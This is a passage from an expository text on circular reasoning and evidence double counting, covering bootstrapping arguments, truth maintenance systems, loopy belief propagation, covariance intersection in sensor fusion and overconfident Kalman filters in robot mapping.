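In Roxanne's case, the premises are the gauge readings, the intermediate claims are her beliefs about the fuel level, and the conclusion is that the gauge is reliable. The readings alone don't make the gauge's reliability any more probable. They seem to only when she combines them with the fuel levels, which she inferred from those same readings. No Feedback therefore blocks her conclusion but still allows her to believe that the tank is full. The principle makes sense because a claim inferred entirely from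 some premises can't contain more evidence than those premises did.

Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg rejects too much and that more modest restrictions would be enough. Some ways of checking a source against itself are useful. A gauge that reads half full, then full, then a quarter full during an hour's drive with no stop for fuel has something wrong with it. A gauge whose reading falls steadily has passed a test it could have failed. This doesn't have to be a counterexample to No Feedback, though, because the pattern of readings is evidence that the gauge works even before Roxanne draws any conclusion about the level in the tank. The evidence is limited, since a gauge that always reads a quarter too high would also pass.

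Other philosophers accept that Roxanne goes wrong but explain it differently. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, such as asking a witness whether he is honest. He defends a qualified version of the view that using a questionable source to judge its own reliability is no worse than using it for anything else. On this view, if the gauge is open to question, Roxanne shouldn't trust it about the fuel level either. *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* attributes at least part of the error to a hidden assumption about how knowledge changes over time, which misuses the principle that a reasoner keeps what she has already learned.

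Barnett's explanation fits the original Roxanne best, because she had no reason to trust her gauge. The Roxanne who has spoken to the mechanic has a reason, but her growing confidence is still unjustified. Programs usually start with some well-founded trust in their sources, and for those programs No Feedback addresses the more important error.

### Finding the circle

A diagram of Roxanne's argument as she would present it contains no loop. She infers the fuel levels from the readings, combines the two into a list of matches, and concludes from the matches that the gauge is reliable. The loop appears only when the diagram includes "the gauge is reliable" as a premise of "the tank is full". A program therefore has to begin by listing the claims, including background claims, and recording what each one rests on.

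The record needs to distinguish premises that support a claim jointly from premises that support it separately. Programmers use *justification* to mean a set of premises that jointly support a claim. "The gauge reads full" and "the gauge is reliable" form one justification for "the tank is full", and the justification fails if either premise does. "Roxanne filled the tank this morning" is another justification for the same claim and would be enough alone. The program draws an arrow from each premise to the claim it supports.

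A program can find a loop with depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another. It marks each claim as open on arrival and as closed after following all the arrows that leave it. If an arrow leads to a claim that is still open, the path has returned to a claim already on it and formed a loop. The search visits each claim once and follows each arrow once, so a network with 10,000 claims and 50,000 arrows takes roughly 60,000 steps.

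A large network can have too many cycles to list, so it is better to find its *strongly connected components*, the largest groups of claims in which every claim can be reached from every other. Every cycle lies inside one of these groups. Any group with more than one claim contains a cycle, and so does a single claim with an arrow to itself. Robert Tarjan's algorithm, published in 1972, finds all the groups in a single depth-first search.

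Claims in a cycle can still be sound if they have outside evidence, like the high river and the flooded road, so the program needs a second step, which decides what to accept:

1. Accept the premises that need no further support, such as recorded observations.
2. Accept any claim that has at least one justification whose premises are all accepted.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

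The remaining claims cannot be traced back to the starting premises. Some lack a premise, and others are supported only by one another. This second step gives the right answer without searching for cycles, but the search helps explain the answer by showing which claims were supporting each other.

The acceptance step also orders the claims. Each accepted claim has a justification whose premises the program accepted earlier, so no claim can be part of its own support. Such support is called *well-founded*.

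### When the evidence goes away

The difference between well-founded and circular support matters most when a program has to take something back. Suppose a laboratory's program has recorded these claims one morning:

- $a$: the freezer thawed overnight
- $b$: the power was off overnight
- $e$: the electricity company sent a message saying that the street had lost power

The program has also recorded three justifications. A power cut ($b$) would thaw the freezer ($a$), so $b$ supports $a$. A thawed freezer suggests a power cut, so $a$ supports $b$. The company's message $e$ also supports $b$. Starting from $e$, the program accepts $b$ and then $a$.

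At noon the company withdraws the message, which it had meant for another street. A naive program deletes $e$ and checks whether each remaining claim still has a justification. It finds that $a$ and $b$ both do, because it still accepts both and each justifies the other. It keeps both claims, and the staff throw away their samples although nobody has opened the freezer.

The program could avoid this by repeating the acceptance step from the beginning after every change. Without $e$, it would have nowhere to start, so it would accept neither $a$ nor $b$. In a large system that changes often, the program would repeat a lot of work.

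Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a way to update only the claims that a change affects. The system labels each claim "in" or "out" and stores every justification the program has found. It also selects one justification as the current support for each "in" claim, so that the chain of current supports leads back to basic premises without passing through any claim twice. In the laboratory example, the current support for $b$ is the justification from $e$, and the current support for $a$ is the justification from $b$. The system keeps the justification from $a$ to $b$ on record but doesn't use it.

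When $e$ goes out, the system follows the current supports forward and suspends every claim that depended on $e$, here $b$ and $a$. It then looks for new support for them without using any suspended claim as a premise. The only other justification for $b$ is $a$, and the only justification for $a$ is $b$, so neither has usable support and both go out.

Now suppose a technician had also photographed a puddle under the freezer. The photograph would restore $a$, and $a$ could then properly support $b$. The stored justification from $a$ to $b$ was valid all along, but $a$ needed support from outside the loop. Because the program had kept that justification on record, it would not have to rediscover it.

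Doyle's system also handles claims that hold by default, such as "the laboratory is open unless there is reason to think that it is a holiday". Justifying such a claim depends on another claim being out, which creates new problems with loops. If a claim is in exactly when it is out, no labelling works. If $a$ is in when $b$ is out, and $b$ is in when $a$ is out, there are two acceptable labellings and the evidence doesn't favour either. In a later paper, Doyle extended this record-keeping from beliefs to all sorts of mental states. Beck (2017) analysed the shortcomings of the original design and showed that its results partly match those of answer set programming, a modern form of logic programming. Like Doyle's system, Beck's treatment requires an acceptable set of beliefs to have an order in which each belief rests on earlier ones.

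Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 avoids the search for new support by labeling each claim with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let $E$ be the assumption that the company's message is correct. Both $a$ and $b$ then have the label $\{E\}$. When the system passes the label of $a$ back to $b$, nothing changes, because $b$ already has it.

Suppose that $a$ also needs the assumption $G$, that the freezer has no backup battery. Its label is then $\{E,G\}$. The loop passes this set from $a$ back to $b$, but the system discards it because $b$ already holds under $E$ alone. A label that goes round a loop always returns with everything it started with and possibly more, so circular support never gives a claim a new basis. When $E$ fails, the program immediately detects that neither claim has a complete set of assumptions left.

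These labels can also expose double counting. If two apparently separate claims both have the label $\{E\}$, they rest on the same message, and a program shouldn't treat them as independent reasons for a third claim. The disadvantage is that labels can grow large. Twenty assumptions can form more than a million sets, and although the system keeps only the smallest sets that suffice, there can still be too many to manage.

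Logic programming reached a similar solution by another path. A logic program is a list of rules, here "$a$ if $b$", "$b$ if $a$" and "$b$ if $e$". In 1978 Keith Clark proposed reading such rules as complete definitions, so that a claim is true exactly when one of its rules applies:

$$a\leftrightarrow b,\qquad b\leftrightarrow (a\lor e).$$

If $e$ is false, these formulas have two solutions, one in which $a$ and $b$ are both false and one in which both are true. The naive laboratory program was in effect keeping the second solution. That solution is consistent, so a search for contradictions wouldn't have found the mistake.

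To exclude that solution, Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf defined *unfounded sets* in work published in full in 1991. A set of claims is unfounded if every rule for every claim in it either has a condition that is already false or depends on a claim in the same set. Once $e$ is false, $a$ and $b$ form an unfounded set, because the rule "$b$ if $e$" has a false condition and the other two rules depend on $a$ or $b$. The program therefore makes both claims false. While $e$ is true, the set isn't unfounded, because the rule "$b$ if $e$" supports $b$ without depending on $a$ or $b$.

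Fangzhen Lin and Yuting Zhao later expressed the same requirement as an extra formula for each loop. For the laboratory it is

$$(a\lor b)\rightarrow e,$$

which means that if anything in the loop is true, its outside support must be true as well. Adding this formula to Clark's definitions removes the unwanted solution. A program with many rules may have an enormous number of loops, so practical solvers add such formulas only when a proposed solution violates one.

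### What the procedure misses

All of these methods work correctly on the graph they are given. But a person or program must first produce that graph from an actual argument, and most of the possible mistakes are in that step.

A program can miss circular reasoning when the same claim appears in two wordings. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately gave a mock argument that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it serves the interests of the community that everyone may express their opinions without restriction. The two halves mean the same thing. A program that compares strings of words would list them as separate claims and draw an arrow from one to the other. If it treats the second half as a basic premise, it accepts the argument as well-founded. Text written by language models can hide circular reasoning in the same way.

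The program could merge claims that have the same meaning, but if it merges claims that are only similar, it can report a circle where there is none. "The power was off all night" and "the power was off at three in the morning" have similar wording and related meanings, but the first implies the second and not the other way round. If the program merges them, an ordinary inference from the first to the second becomes an arrow from a claim to itself.

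Unstated premises are harder to handle. People say "the gauge reads full, so the tank is full" and leave out that the gauge works. McKeon's account counts such indirect premises, but which ones belong in the graph depends on what a particular reasoner would have to accept. The graph for the new colleague who judged the secretary by her minutes needs an arrow that the auditor's doesn't. A program that adds too few of these premises will miss circles, and one that adds too many can turn any argument into a circle, since a gap in an argument can always be filled by assuming its conclusion.

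For some arguments, even experts disagree about which arrows to draw. Wright's diagnosis of Moore amounts to adding an arrow from "there is a material world" to the step from the experience to the hand, and Pryor's amounts to leaving it out. The graph has a cycle only if that arrow is included. A search algorithm can't settle the dispute, because someone has to decide whether to include the arrow before the algorithm runs.

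A complete graph can also leave inflated confidence undetected. In the version where the mechanic has tested Roxanne's gauge, "the gauge is reliable" has support from outside the loop, so every claim is properly in and is accepted under Doyle's system, de Kleer's labels and the test for unfounded sets. If Roxanne then used her readings to raise her confidence in the better gauge from 50 to 72 percent, none of these methods would detect the problem, because they record whether a claim has support and not how much.

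A test based on Marc Alspector-Kelly's 2015 account of why certain arguments fail can catch some of the circles that the graph doesn't show. The test is whether a check would still have approved a claim if the claim were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the account with an informant. Asking her whether she is sincere is useless, because she will say yes whether she is or not. Roxanne's comparison fails for the same reason, since a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record. Checking the gauge against a dipstick would not have produced that record if the gauge were broken. An engineer can sometimes run this test by feeding a program readings from a gauge known to be broken and seeing whether the program still reports that the gauge is reliable. This requires knowing how the source would behave if it failed, but it doesn't require anyone to have written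 down the missing premise.

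## How can probabilities pass through a network without being counted again?

Unlike Doyle's and de Kleer's systems, a probabilistic network gives every claim a probability. It passes evidence along the links between claims, and that evidence can come back along the same links and be counted a second time. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed *belief propagation*, a method that prevents this in any network without loops.

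### Three villages in a row

Suppose villages A, B and C lie in that order along a valley, and each is equally likely to have fog or clear weather. Neighbouring villages have the same weather 80 percent of the time. Once we know the weather in B, learning the weather in A doesn't change the probability of fog in C. A driver in A reports fog, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the probability of fog in A rises from 50 to 80 percent.

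B probably has fog too. The probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or odds of 2.125 to 1, and these odds are the message that A sends to B. In general, odds of $r$ at one end of a link become

$$\frac{4r+1}{r+4}$$

at the other end. B sends its odds of 2.125 on to C, where they arrive as 1.551, which is a probability of 60.8 percent.

B also has to send a message to A. If it sent its full odds of 2.125, they would arrive as 1.551. A would multiply its own odds of 4 by that and reach 86.1 percent, although nobody had made a second observation. Under Pearl's rule, a message leaves out whatever came from the node receiving it. Without A's contribution, B has only even odds to send, so A stays at 80 percent.

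Now suppose that a second driver independently reports fog in C, also with a likelihood ratio of 4. C sends 2.125 to B, and B passes this on to A as 1.551. A's probability rises to 86.1 percent, and this time the increase is correct. The same number reached A in the first case, but there it was A's own evidence coming back rather than new evidence. The rule gets both cases right because B stores what came from A separately from what came from C.

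For any network, the message from node $i$ to node $j$ is

$$m_{i\to j}(x_j)=\sum_{x_i}\phi_i(x_i)\,\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\prod_{k\ne j}m_{k\to i}(x_i).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is node $i$'s own evidence, $\psi_{ij}$ measures how well a value at $i$ fits a value at $j$, and the product covers the messages from all of $i$'s neighbours except $j$. Node $i$ calculates its own probability by multiplying $\phi_i$ by the messages from all its neighbours, including $j$.

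The result is exact in a network without loops, because cutting any link splits the network into two separate parts. Each message across that link contains all the evidence from one part and none from the other, so each piece of evidence reaches each node once. The method also takes little computation, because each link carries only one message in each direction. A chain of 1,000 nodes needs 1,998 messages.

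### One more link

Suppose a side valley also links A directly to C, and this link, like the other two, favours matching weather over different weather by 4 to 1. The first driver's report from A is again the only evidence, so the correct probability of fog in A is still 80 percent. In B and C it is now 73.7 percent, because each is connected to A both directly and through the other.

Belief propagation gives a different answer. A sends 2.125 to B, B sends 1.551 to C, and C sends 1.298 to A. Every node has followed the rule. C left out what came directly from A, but the driver's report also reached C through B. The report travels the other way round too, through C and then B, and returns to A as another 1.298. A multiplies 4 × 1.298 × 1.298 and reaches 87.1 percent. It then sends out slightly stronger messages, which return slightly stronger, until the probabilities settle at 87.9 percent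 for A and 79.9 percent for B and C.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the links favour matching weather. A link that favours it by 4 to 1 passes on at most 60 percent of the log-odds that enter it, so at most 22 percent remains after a trip round the triangle. If each link favoured matching weather by 99 to 1, nearly all of it would remain, and A's probability would settle at 99.96 percent, although the single report justifies only 80 percent.

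A loop can also make a probability too low. If the link between B and C favoured opposite weather by 4 to 1, the report of fog in A would return to A as evidence of clear weather, and the probability of fog there would settle at 71.8 percent.

### What survives in a loop

In all three triangles, belief propagation gives the wrong probability of fog in A but is right that fog is more likely than not. Yair Weiss (2000) proved that belief propagation always identifies the more likely answer on a single loop of yes-or-no nodes. He showed that propagation around a loop gives the same result as propagation along a very long chain in which the same nodes repeat, each with its own copy of the evidence. If each piece of evidence is copied about equally often, the copying inflates confidence but tends not to change which answer is judged more likely.

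Weiss also found how to recover the correct probability for such a loop. Let $b$ be the probability at which a node settles, and let $q$ be the factor by which the remaining error shrinks on each trip once the messages are close to settling. The correct probability is

$$p=\frac{b+q(1-b)}{1+q}.$$

In the first triangle, $b$ is 0.879 and $q$ is 0.117, so the formula gives 0.80. With the 99-to-1 links, $b$ is 0.9996 and $q$ is 0.25, and the formula again gives 0.80.

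With several loops, some evidence may have many more copies than other evidence, and there is no such guarantee. Kevin Murphy, Weiss and Michael Jordan (1999) compared propagation with exact calculation on four kinds of network, including one for monitoring patients and one for medical diagnosis. The probabilities often settled, and when they did they were usually close to the correct ones. On the diagnosis network they oscillated and had no obvious relation to the correct answers. Simple methods of stopping the oscillation led to wrong results, so a program that forces its messages to settle can remove the visible sign of an error and still give wrong probabilities.

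Weiss and William Freeman (2001) proved that if propagation settles in a network of numerical quantities with normally distributed errors, the means it computes are exactly right, however many loops there are. The variances are generally wrong. For example, three quantities in a triangle might each have a variance of 1 once the other two are known, with a correlation of 0.4 between any two once the third is known. The correct variance of each quantity is then 2.14, but propagation settles at 1.67.

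These results make propagation in loops useful when a system only needs the best answer. Decoders for turbo codes, a family of error-correcting codes, use it to decide whether each bit is a 0 or a 1, and they don't need the exact probabilities. Propagation in loops is riskier when another program will use the probability as evidence, because the inflated confidence then enters that program's calculation.

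Two kinds of exact calculation avoid the problem. The first, used in the *junction tree* method, merges nodes into clusters until no loops remain. The three villages become one cluster with eight combinations of weather. A cluster of 21 yes-or-no nodes has about two million combinations, which a computer can handle, but a cluster of 100 has about $10^{30}$.

The second method, *conditioning*, fixes the value of enough nodes to cut every loop and repeats the calculation for each possible set of values. Here, fixing A is enough. With fog in A, the probability of fog in B is 89.5 percent, and with clear weather in A it is 10.5 percent. Weighting these by 80 and 20 percent gives the correct 73.7 percent. The number of calculations doubles with every extra yes-or-no node that must be fixed. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in general networks is NP-hard, so probably no method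 is fast for all of them.

### When estimators pass on each other's data

The same problem, data incest, arises when sensors exchange estimates. McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy (2003) worked on removing it from networks designed to survive the loss of some of their parts, and Brehard and Krishnamurthy (2007) worked on removing it optimally from Bayesian estimators. Ajgl and Straka (2024) write in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* that they know of no proper definition of the term. They think the intuition is clear for a fixed quantity with independent measurement errors but fails in more general settings.

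The fault can be shown with a fixed quantity. Suppose stations A, B and C each measure the depth of a lake, with independent errors of variance 4. A measures 10 metres, B measures 14 and C measures 12. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. When independent estimates are combined, their precisions add, just as the log-odds of independent reports do.

A sends its measurement to both B and C. B averages it with its own, gets 12 metres with a precision of 1/2, and sends this estimate to C. C now has its own measurement and A's, each with a precision of 1/4, and B's estimate, with a precision of 1/2. If C treats all three as independent, it calculates a depth of 11.5 metres with a total precision of 1, and hence a variance of 1.

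Three independent measurements justify a precision of only 3/4, equivalent to a variance of 1.33, and a depth estimate of 12 metres. C gave half the total weight to A's measurement, so the actual variance of its estimate is 1.5. Double counting therefore made C's estimate less accurate as well as overconfident.

If C knows what the two incoming estimates share, it can subtract it. For two estimates with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$ that both include the same earlier estimate, the correct precision is

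$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{1}{P_1}+\frac{1}{P_2}-\frac{1}{P_{\text{shared}}}.$$

Subtracting A's extra precision of 1/4 lowers C's total precision from 1 to 3/4. The depth is corrected in the same way. A's extra contribution to the precision-weighted sum is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, so the sum falls from 11.5 to 9, and dividing 9 by 3/4 gives 12 metres. The equivalent for probability distributions is to multiply the two distributions and divide the product by the shared one. Under Pearl's rule, B makes the same correction by removing A's contribution before replying to A.

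Some sensor networks keep a *channel filter* for each link, which stores the information that has already crossed it so that the next message can leave it out. This works if there is only one route between any two sensors. If there are more, information may already have arrived by another link, which the filter doesn't cover. The network then needs a provenance record for every estimate. In *Overlapping Covariance Intersection*, Pedroso, Batista and Heemels (2026) write that tracking the correlations between estimates becomes infeasible in very large systems.

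Subtracting shared measurements also isn't enough when the quantity being estimated changes. If three radars track an aircraft that turns unexpectedly, all three predictions will be wrong in the same direction, even if the radars have never exchanged data. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* that the best linear combination of estimates requires the covariance between every pair of errors, which a sensor in a distributed network usually can't calculate from local information.

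### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

It isn't safe to assume a plausible value for an unknown correlation. An engineer who averages two estimates, each with variance 4, and assumes a correlation of 0.5 will report a variance of 3. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the correct variance is 4. Cros and colleagues point out that the calculation has to allow for every possible set of correlations, because choosing any single one can underestimate the error.

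Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed *covariance intersection* in 1997 for this purpose. For two estimates $x_a$ and $x_b$ with variances $P_a$ and $P_b$, it chooses a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{\omega}{P_a}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_b},\qquad x=P\left(\frac{\omega x_a}{P_a}+\frac{(1-\omega)x_b}{P_b}\right).$$

Ordinary fusion adds the two precisions, while covariance intersection takes their weighted average. For two copies of an estimate with variance 4, ordinary fusion gives a variance of 2. Covariance intersection gives 4 for any weight $\omega$, which is correct because the second copy adds no information.

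The reported variance is never too small, whatever the correlation. The error of the combined estimate varies most when the two original errors are perfectly correlated, and its variance is then

$$P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{P_a}}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sqrt{P_b}}\right)^2.$$

The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so this is at most $P^2(\omega/P_a+(1-\omega)/P_b)$. The expression in brackets is $1/P$, so the bound equals $P$.

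When the estimate is a single number, choosing $\omega$ to minimize the variance simply keeps the better of the two estimates. The method is more useful when an estimate has several components, because each source may estimate different components better. $P_a$ and $P_b$ are then matrices of the components' variances and covariances, and the formula stays the same with matrix inverses.

Suppose one sensor locates a boat with variance 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and another has these variances reversed. With $\omega=1/2$, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. This is much better overall than either sensor alone, and it is safe even if their errors are related. If the sensors were independent, the correct variance would be 0.9. Engineers usually choose the $\omega$ that minimises either the sum of the variances or the determinant of the covariance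 matrix, which measures the overall size of the uncertainty.

*Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (Moskovich and Carmi, 2014) expresses the protection against double counting as two rules that covariance intersection satisfies. First, combining an estimate with itself changes nothing. Second, combining estimates $a$ and $b$ and then combining the result with $c$ gives the same answer as combining $c$ with $a$ and with $b$ separately and then combining those two results, as long as the weights are the same. Although $c$ enters the second procedure by two routes, it counts only once.

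Their framework also has a version for probabilities, which raises each distribution to the power of its weight before multiplying them. For a yes-or-no claim, this amounts to averaging the log-odds instead of adding them. If two listings each give a 70 percent chance that the pharmacy is open, the combined probability stays at 70 percent. That is right if one listing copied the other, but too low if the two were checked independently.

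Covariance intersection's guarantee holds only if the incoming variances don't understate the errors, as Daeichian and Honarvar (2018) state in *Modified Covariance Intersection for Data Fusion in Distributed Non-homogeneous Monitoring Systems Network*. If a sensor has already counted some data twice and reports a variance of 1 when the real figure is 4, covariance intersection will use the 1 without correcting it. A network therefore has to use the method everywhere that unknown correlations can enter, not just at the final node.

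Thierry Denœux's *cautious rule* (2008) applies the same idea to belief functions, which let a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose a report gives a claim support of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. When two of these reports agree, the usual method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the uncommitted parts to get 0.16, which raises the support to 0.84. The cautious rule takes the smaller of the uncommitted parts, so the support stays at 0.6. If the second report gives support of 0.7 instead, the result is 0.7. To combine more complex evidence, the rule first breaks it down into simple pieces like these.

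### The price of caution

All these rules underuse evidence from independent sources. The average of ten independent estimates, each with variance 4, has variance 0.4, but covariance intersection still gives a variance of 4. *State Estimation* (2026) says the method treats all source data as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information in them.

Much of the loss may be in the stated confidence rather than in the estimate. With equal weights, covariance intersection averages the ten numbers, which is the best way to combine them if they are independent. But the variance it reports is then ten times too large, so the next program to receive the average will give it too little weight.

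Covariance intersection has the smallest guaranteed variance of any linear rule for combining two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. Cros and colleagues credit the general proof, published in 2015, to Reinhardt and others. To get a better result, a system needs some information about how the estimates' errors are related, and researchers have developed versions of covariance intersection for different kinds of partial information.

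*Split covariance intersection*, also by Julier and Uhlmann, divides each error into a part with unknown correlations and a part known to be independent. If their variances are $U_i$ and $I_i$, estimate $i$ contributes a precision of

$$\frac{\omega_i}{U_i+\omega_i I_i}.$$

If two estimates each have a variance of 4, half from the independent part and half from the part whose correlation is unknown, then with equal weights each adds 0.5/(2+1) = 1/6 to the inverse of the combined variance, which is therefore 3. This is correct if the unknown parts are identical, since averaging then halves only the independent part. Ordinary fusion would give 2 and covariance intersection 4.

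The split version can also use an upper limit on the correlation. If an engineer knows only that the correlation between the two estimates is at most 0.3, she can treat 30 percent of each variance as the unknown part. The combined variance is then 2.6 instead of 4.

*Inverse covariance intersection*, which Noack and others introduced in 2017, is for two estimates that share some unknown earlier information but are otherwise independent. This is data incest in its simplest form. The method adds the two precisions, as ordinary fusion does, and then subtracts an upper limit on what they could share:

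$$P^{-1}=P_a^{-1}+P_b^{-1}-\left(\omega P_a+(1-\omega)P_b\right)^{-1}.$$

For the two sensors that locate the boat, the variance in each direction is then 1/(1 + 1/9 − 1/5), or about 1.10. The estimate improves because each sensor is accurate in a different direction. The first sensor can't have got its accurate north-south position from a source it shares with the second, or the second would be accurate in that direction too.

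| What the system knows about the boat sensors' errors | Rule | Variance in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | Ordinary fusion | 0.90 |
| The estimates share some earlier information and are otherwise independent | Inverse covariance intersection | 1.10 |
| Half of each variance is independent | Split covariance intersection | 1.35 |
| Nothing | Covariance intersection | 1.80 |

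The inverse method recovers most of the loss in this example, but its assumptions are strict. Ajgl and Straka report from their earlier work that its guarantee may fail if the incoming variances are upper limits instead of exact values, if a system reuses estimates, or if the quantity being estimated changes over time. Covariance intersection produces such upper limits, so a network can't freely mix the two methods.

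Ajgl and Straka also studied the opposite case, in which the two estimates share an unknown error instead of information. They found that knowing this doesn't improve the best single guarantee, which would still be 1.80 for the boat sensors. Knowing it does help when a system has to use weights that aren't optimal, such as those of a plain average.

Engineers often have a good model of how unpredictably a target moves, even when they don't know which data the trackers have exchanged. Split covariance intersection can't use that model, because the target's motion causes an error common to all trackers, and the method treats any error that isn't independent as having an unknown correlation. In *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (2024), Cros, Amblard and colleagues introduced a version that can use errors with a known correlation. They proved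 in their 2025 paper that it gives the smallest possible guaranteed error bound for two estimates.

The 2025 paper tested the new version on four simulated sensors in a ring, which tracked an object moving along a line. One sensor measured position, two measured velocity and one measured acceleration, and each exchanged estimates with its two neighbours. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the guaranteed variances were about 20 percent lower than those of split covariance intersection for position, 5 percent lower for velocity and 1 percent lower for acceleration. The actual errors stayed within the guarantees. The new version needed no extra communication, and the amount of computation it required grew at the same rate.

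These are modest gains over a method that was already less conservative than covariance intersection, and the proof covers only two estimates. With three or more, both covariance intersection and its extensions can report a larger variance than necessary. Even for a sensor with a single neighbour, the proof no longer applies by the second exchange, when the sensor is in effect combining three related estimates. A general search for the smallest guaranteed bound is possible, but Cros and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use.

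For many sources, Pedroso, Heemels and Batista (2026) use *overlapping covariance intersection*, which draws on partial knowledge of which errors are related. They give the example of satellites manoeuvring to avoid debris, where overconfidence from double counting could have serious consequences. A satellite operator has reason to accept some excess caution, but a provenance record showing which measurements are independent would let the operator give those measurements full weight.

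## How do estimators come to confirm their own errors?

An estimator that exchanges no information with its neighbours can still become overconfident, because its current estimate may affect how it interprets new readings or where it collects them. An analyst can become overconfident in a similar way by using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it.

### A robot that stands still

A *Kalman filter* estimates a changing quantity, such as a train's position, from noisy readings. It repeats two steps. To predict, it moves the last estimate forward using a model of the motion, and increases the variance to allow for unexpected changes in speed. To correct, it moves the prediction part of the way towards a new reading. If the prediction $\hat x$ has variance $P$ and the reading $z$ has variance $R$, then

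$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad \hat x_{\text{new}}=\hat x+K(z-\hat x),\qquad P_{\text{new}}=(1-K)P.$$

Suppose the filter predicts that a train is 100 metres along the track, with a variance of 4, and a sensor with the same variance puts it at 106. Then $K$ is 0.5, so the new estimate is 103 metres with a variance of 2. If the sensor had put the train at 150 metres, the estimate would have been 125, still with a variance of 2. The formula for the variance doesn't contain the reading, so the variance shrinks however much the reading and the prediction disagree. This is correct if the model and its variances are correct, but neither step checks whether they are.

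A robot that maps its surroundings has a further problem, because the distances and angles it measures vary nonlinearly with its position. The *extended Kalman filter* replaces each curve with its tangent at the current estimate, a step called linearising. The tangent's slope determines how much information the filter takes from a reading about each quantity, so the current estimate partly determines what the reading is treated as evidence for.

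Julier and Uhlmann, who invented covariance intersection, found a simple case in which this goes wrong. In *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (2001), they simulated a robot that stands still and repeatedly measures the distance and direction of one beacon about 120 metres away. The robot starts with a typical error of 5 degrees in its heading, the compass direction it faces. Its sensor is typically off by half a metre in distance and 1 degree in direction.

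The robot cannot learn its heading from these readings, because it measures the beacon's direction relative to its own front. If someone turned the robot by 10 degrees and moved the beacon round it by the same angle, every reading would be the same. The heading should therefore stay as uncertain as it was at the start. In the simulation, the heading's variance fell to less than 6 percent of its starting value, so the filter reported a typical error of about 1.2 degrees instead of 5.

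The filter uses the robot's heading to place the beacon on its map, so an error in the heading moves the beacon around a circle centred on the robot and leaves its distance from the robot unchanged. But the filter approximates the circle with a straight line that touches it at the first estimate of the beacon's position. Later readings shift the beacon's estimated direction, perhaps by 1 degree, and the new line of sight no longer meets the straight line at a right angle. The filter then calculates that each degree of heading error changes the distance to the beacon by about 4 centimetres, when the correct figure is zero, so it treats the distance reading as evidence about the heading. One such reading has little effect, but the estimate shifts with every reading, and the small reductions in the heading's variance add up.

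Engineers often try to correct an overconfident filter by setting its assumed sensor noise higher than the actual noise. Julier and Uhlmann proved that this can't fix the problem, because if the heading estimate changes at one finite noise level, it changes at every finite noise level.

The false confidence makes the filter give too little weight to real evidence when it arrives. Suppose the robot later gets a compass with a typical error of 5 degrees. If the filter still had its original variance, it would move the heading halfway towards the compass reading. With 6 percent of that variance, it moves the heading less than 6 percent of the way, so it keeps most of its original error.

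Short experiments can miss this problem. Julier and Uhlmann also simulated a robot driving in a circle among five beacons. Its errors stayed within the filter's reported limits for the first 3,000 time steps, but the map became inconsistent with those limits before step 5,000. They suggest that other researchers overlooked the problem because most published runs lasted only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass.

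Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis later explained the general case, including robots that move, in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (simultaneous localization and mapping). Readings taken relative to the robot can't show how far the whole map is shifted east to west, how far it is shifted north to south, or how far it is rotated. They proved that the standard filter leaves only the two shifts undetermined. The filter gains false information about the rotation because it linearises at a different estimate each time.

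Their repair is to calculate the slopes from the first estimate of each position, even after better estimates are available. This makes the slopes less accurate but consistent with one another, so a heading error no longer seems to affect the readings. Liu, Song and Huang extended the repair to teams of robots in *First Estimate Jacobian EKF for Multi-robot SLAM*.

To find out whether a filter is overconfident, Huang and colleagues compared its squared errors with the variances it reported. For a single number, the test divides the squared error by the reported variance. The average over many runs should be 1, and a higher average means that the filter is overconfident. For an estimate with several components, the score is

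$$e^{\mathsf T}P^{-1}e,$$

where $e$ lists the errors and $P$ is the reported covariance matrix. The average should equal the number of components, which is 3 for a robot's two coordinates and heading, and 2 for a landmark's coordinates.

Huang and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a robot driving ten laps past 20 landmarks. They compared the standard filter and their own with an ideal filter that calculates its slopes from the true positions, which no real robot could do. They also tested an earlier repair that draws the map relative to the robot.

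| Filter | Robot score (should be 3) | Landmark score (should be 2) | Typical landmark error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.05 | 2.10 | 0.95 m |
| First estimates | 3.68 | 2.35 | 0.98 m |
| Map relative to robot | 6.70 | 6.65 | 1.16 m |
| Standard | 12.79 | 12.93 | 2.08 m |

The standard filter's squared errors for the robot were about four times what it reported. Its landmark positions were half as accurate as the new filter's, although both processed the same readings. To make the effect easier to see, Huang and colleagues simulated sensors noisier than most real ones, so a typical robot would have a smaller problem. In a second set of runs, where the robot kept exploring new ground, even the ideal filter scored 4.16 for the robot, so better slopes remove most of the overconfidence but not all of it.

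The test requires the true positions, which engineers have in a simulation or on a surveyed site. In the field, they can compare each reading with the filter's prediction. This catches many faults but would miss the stationary robot's, because a wrong heading doesn't affect how well the filter predicts the readings.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

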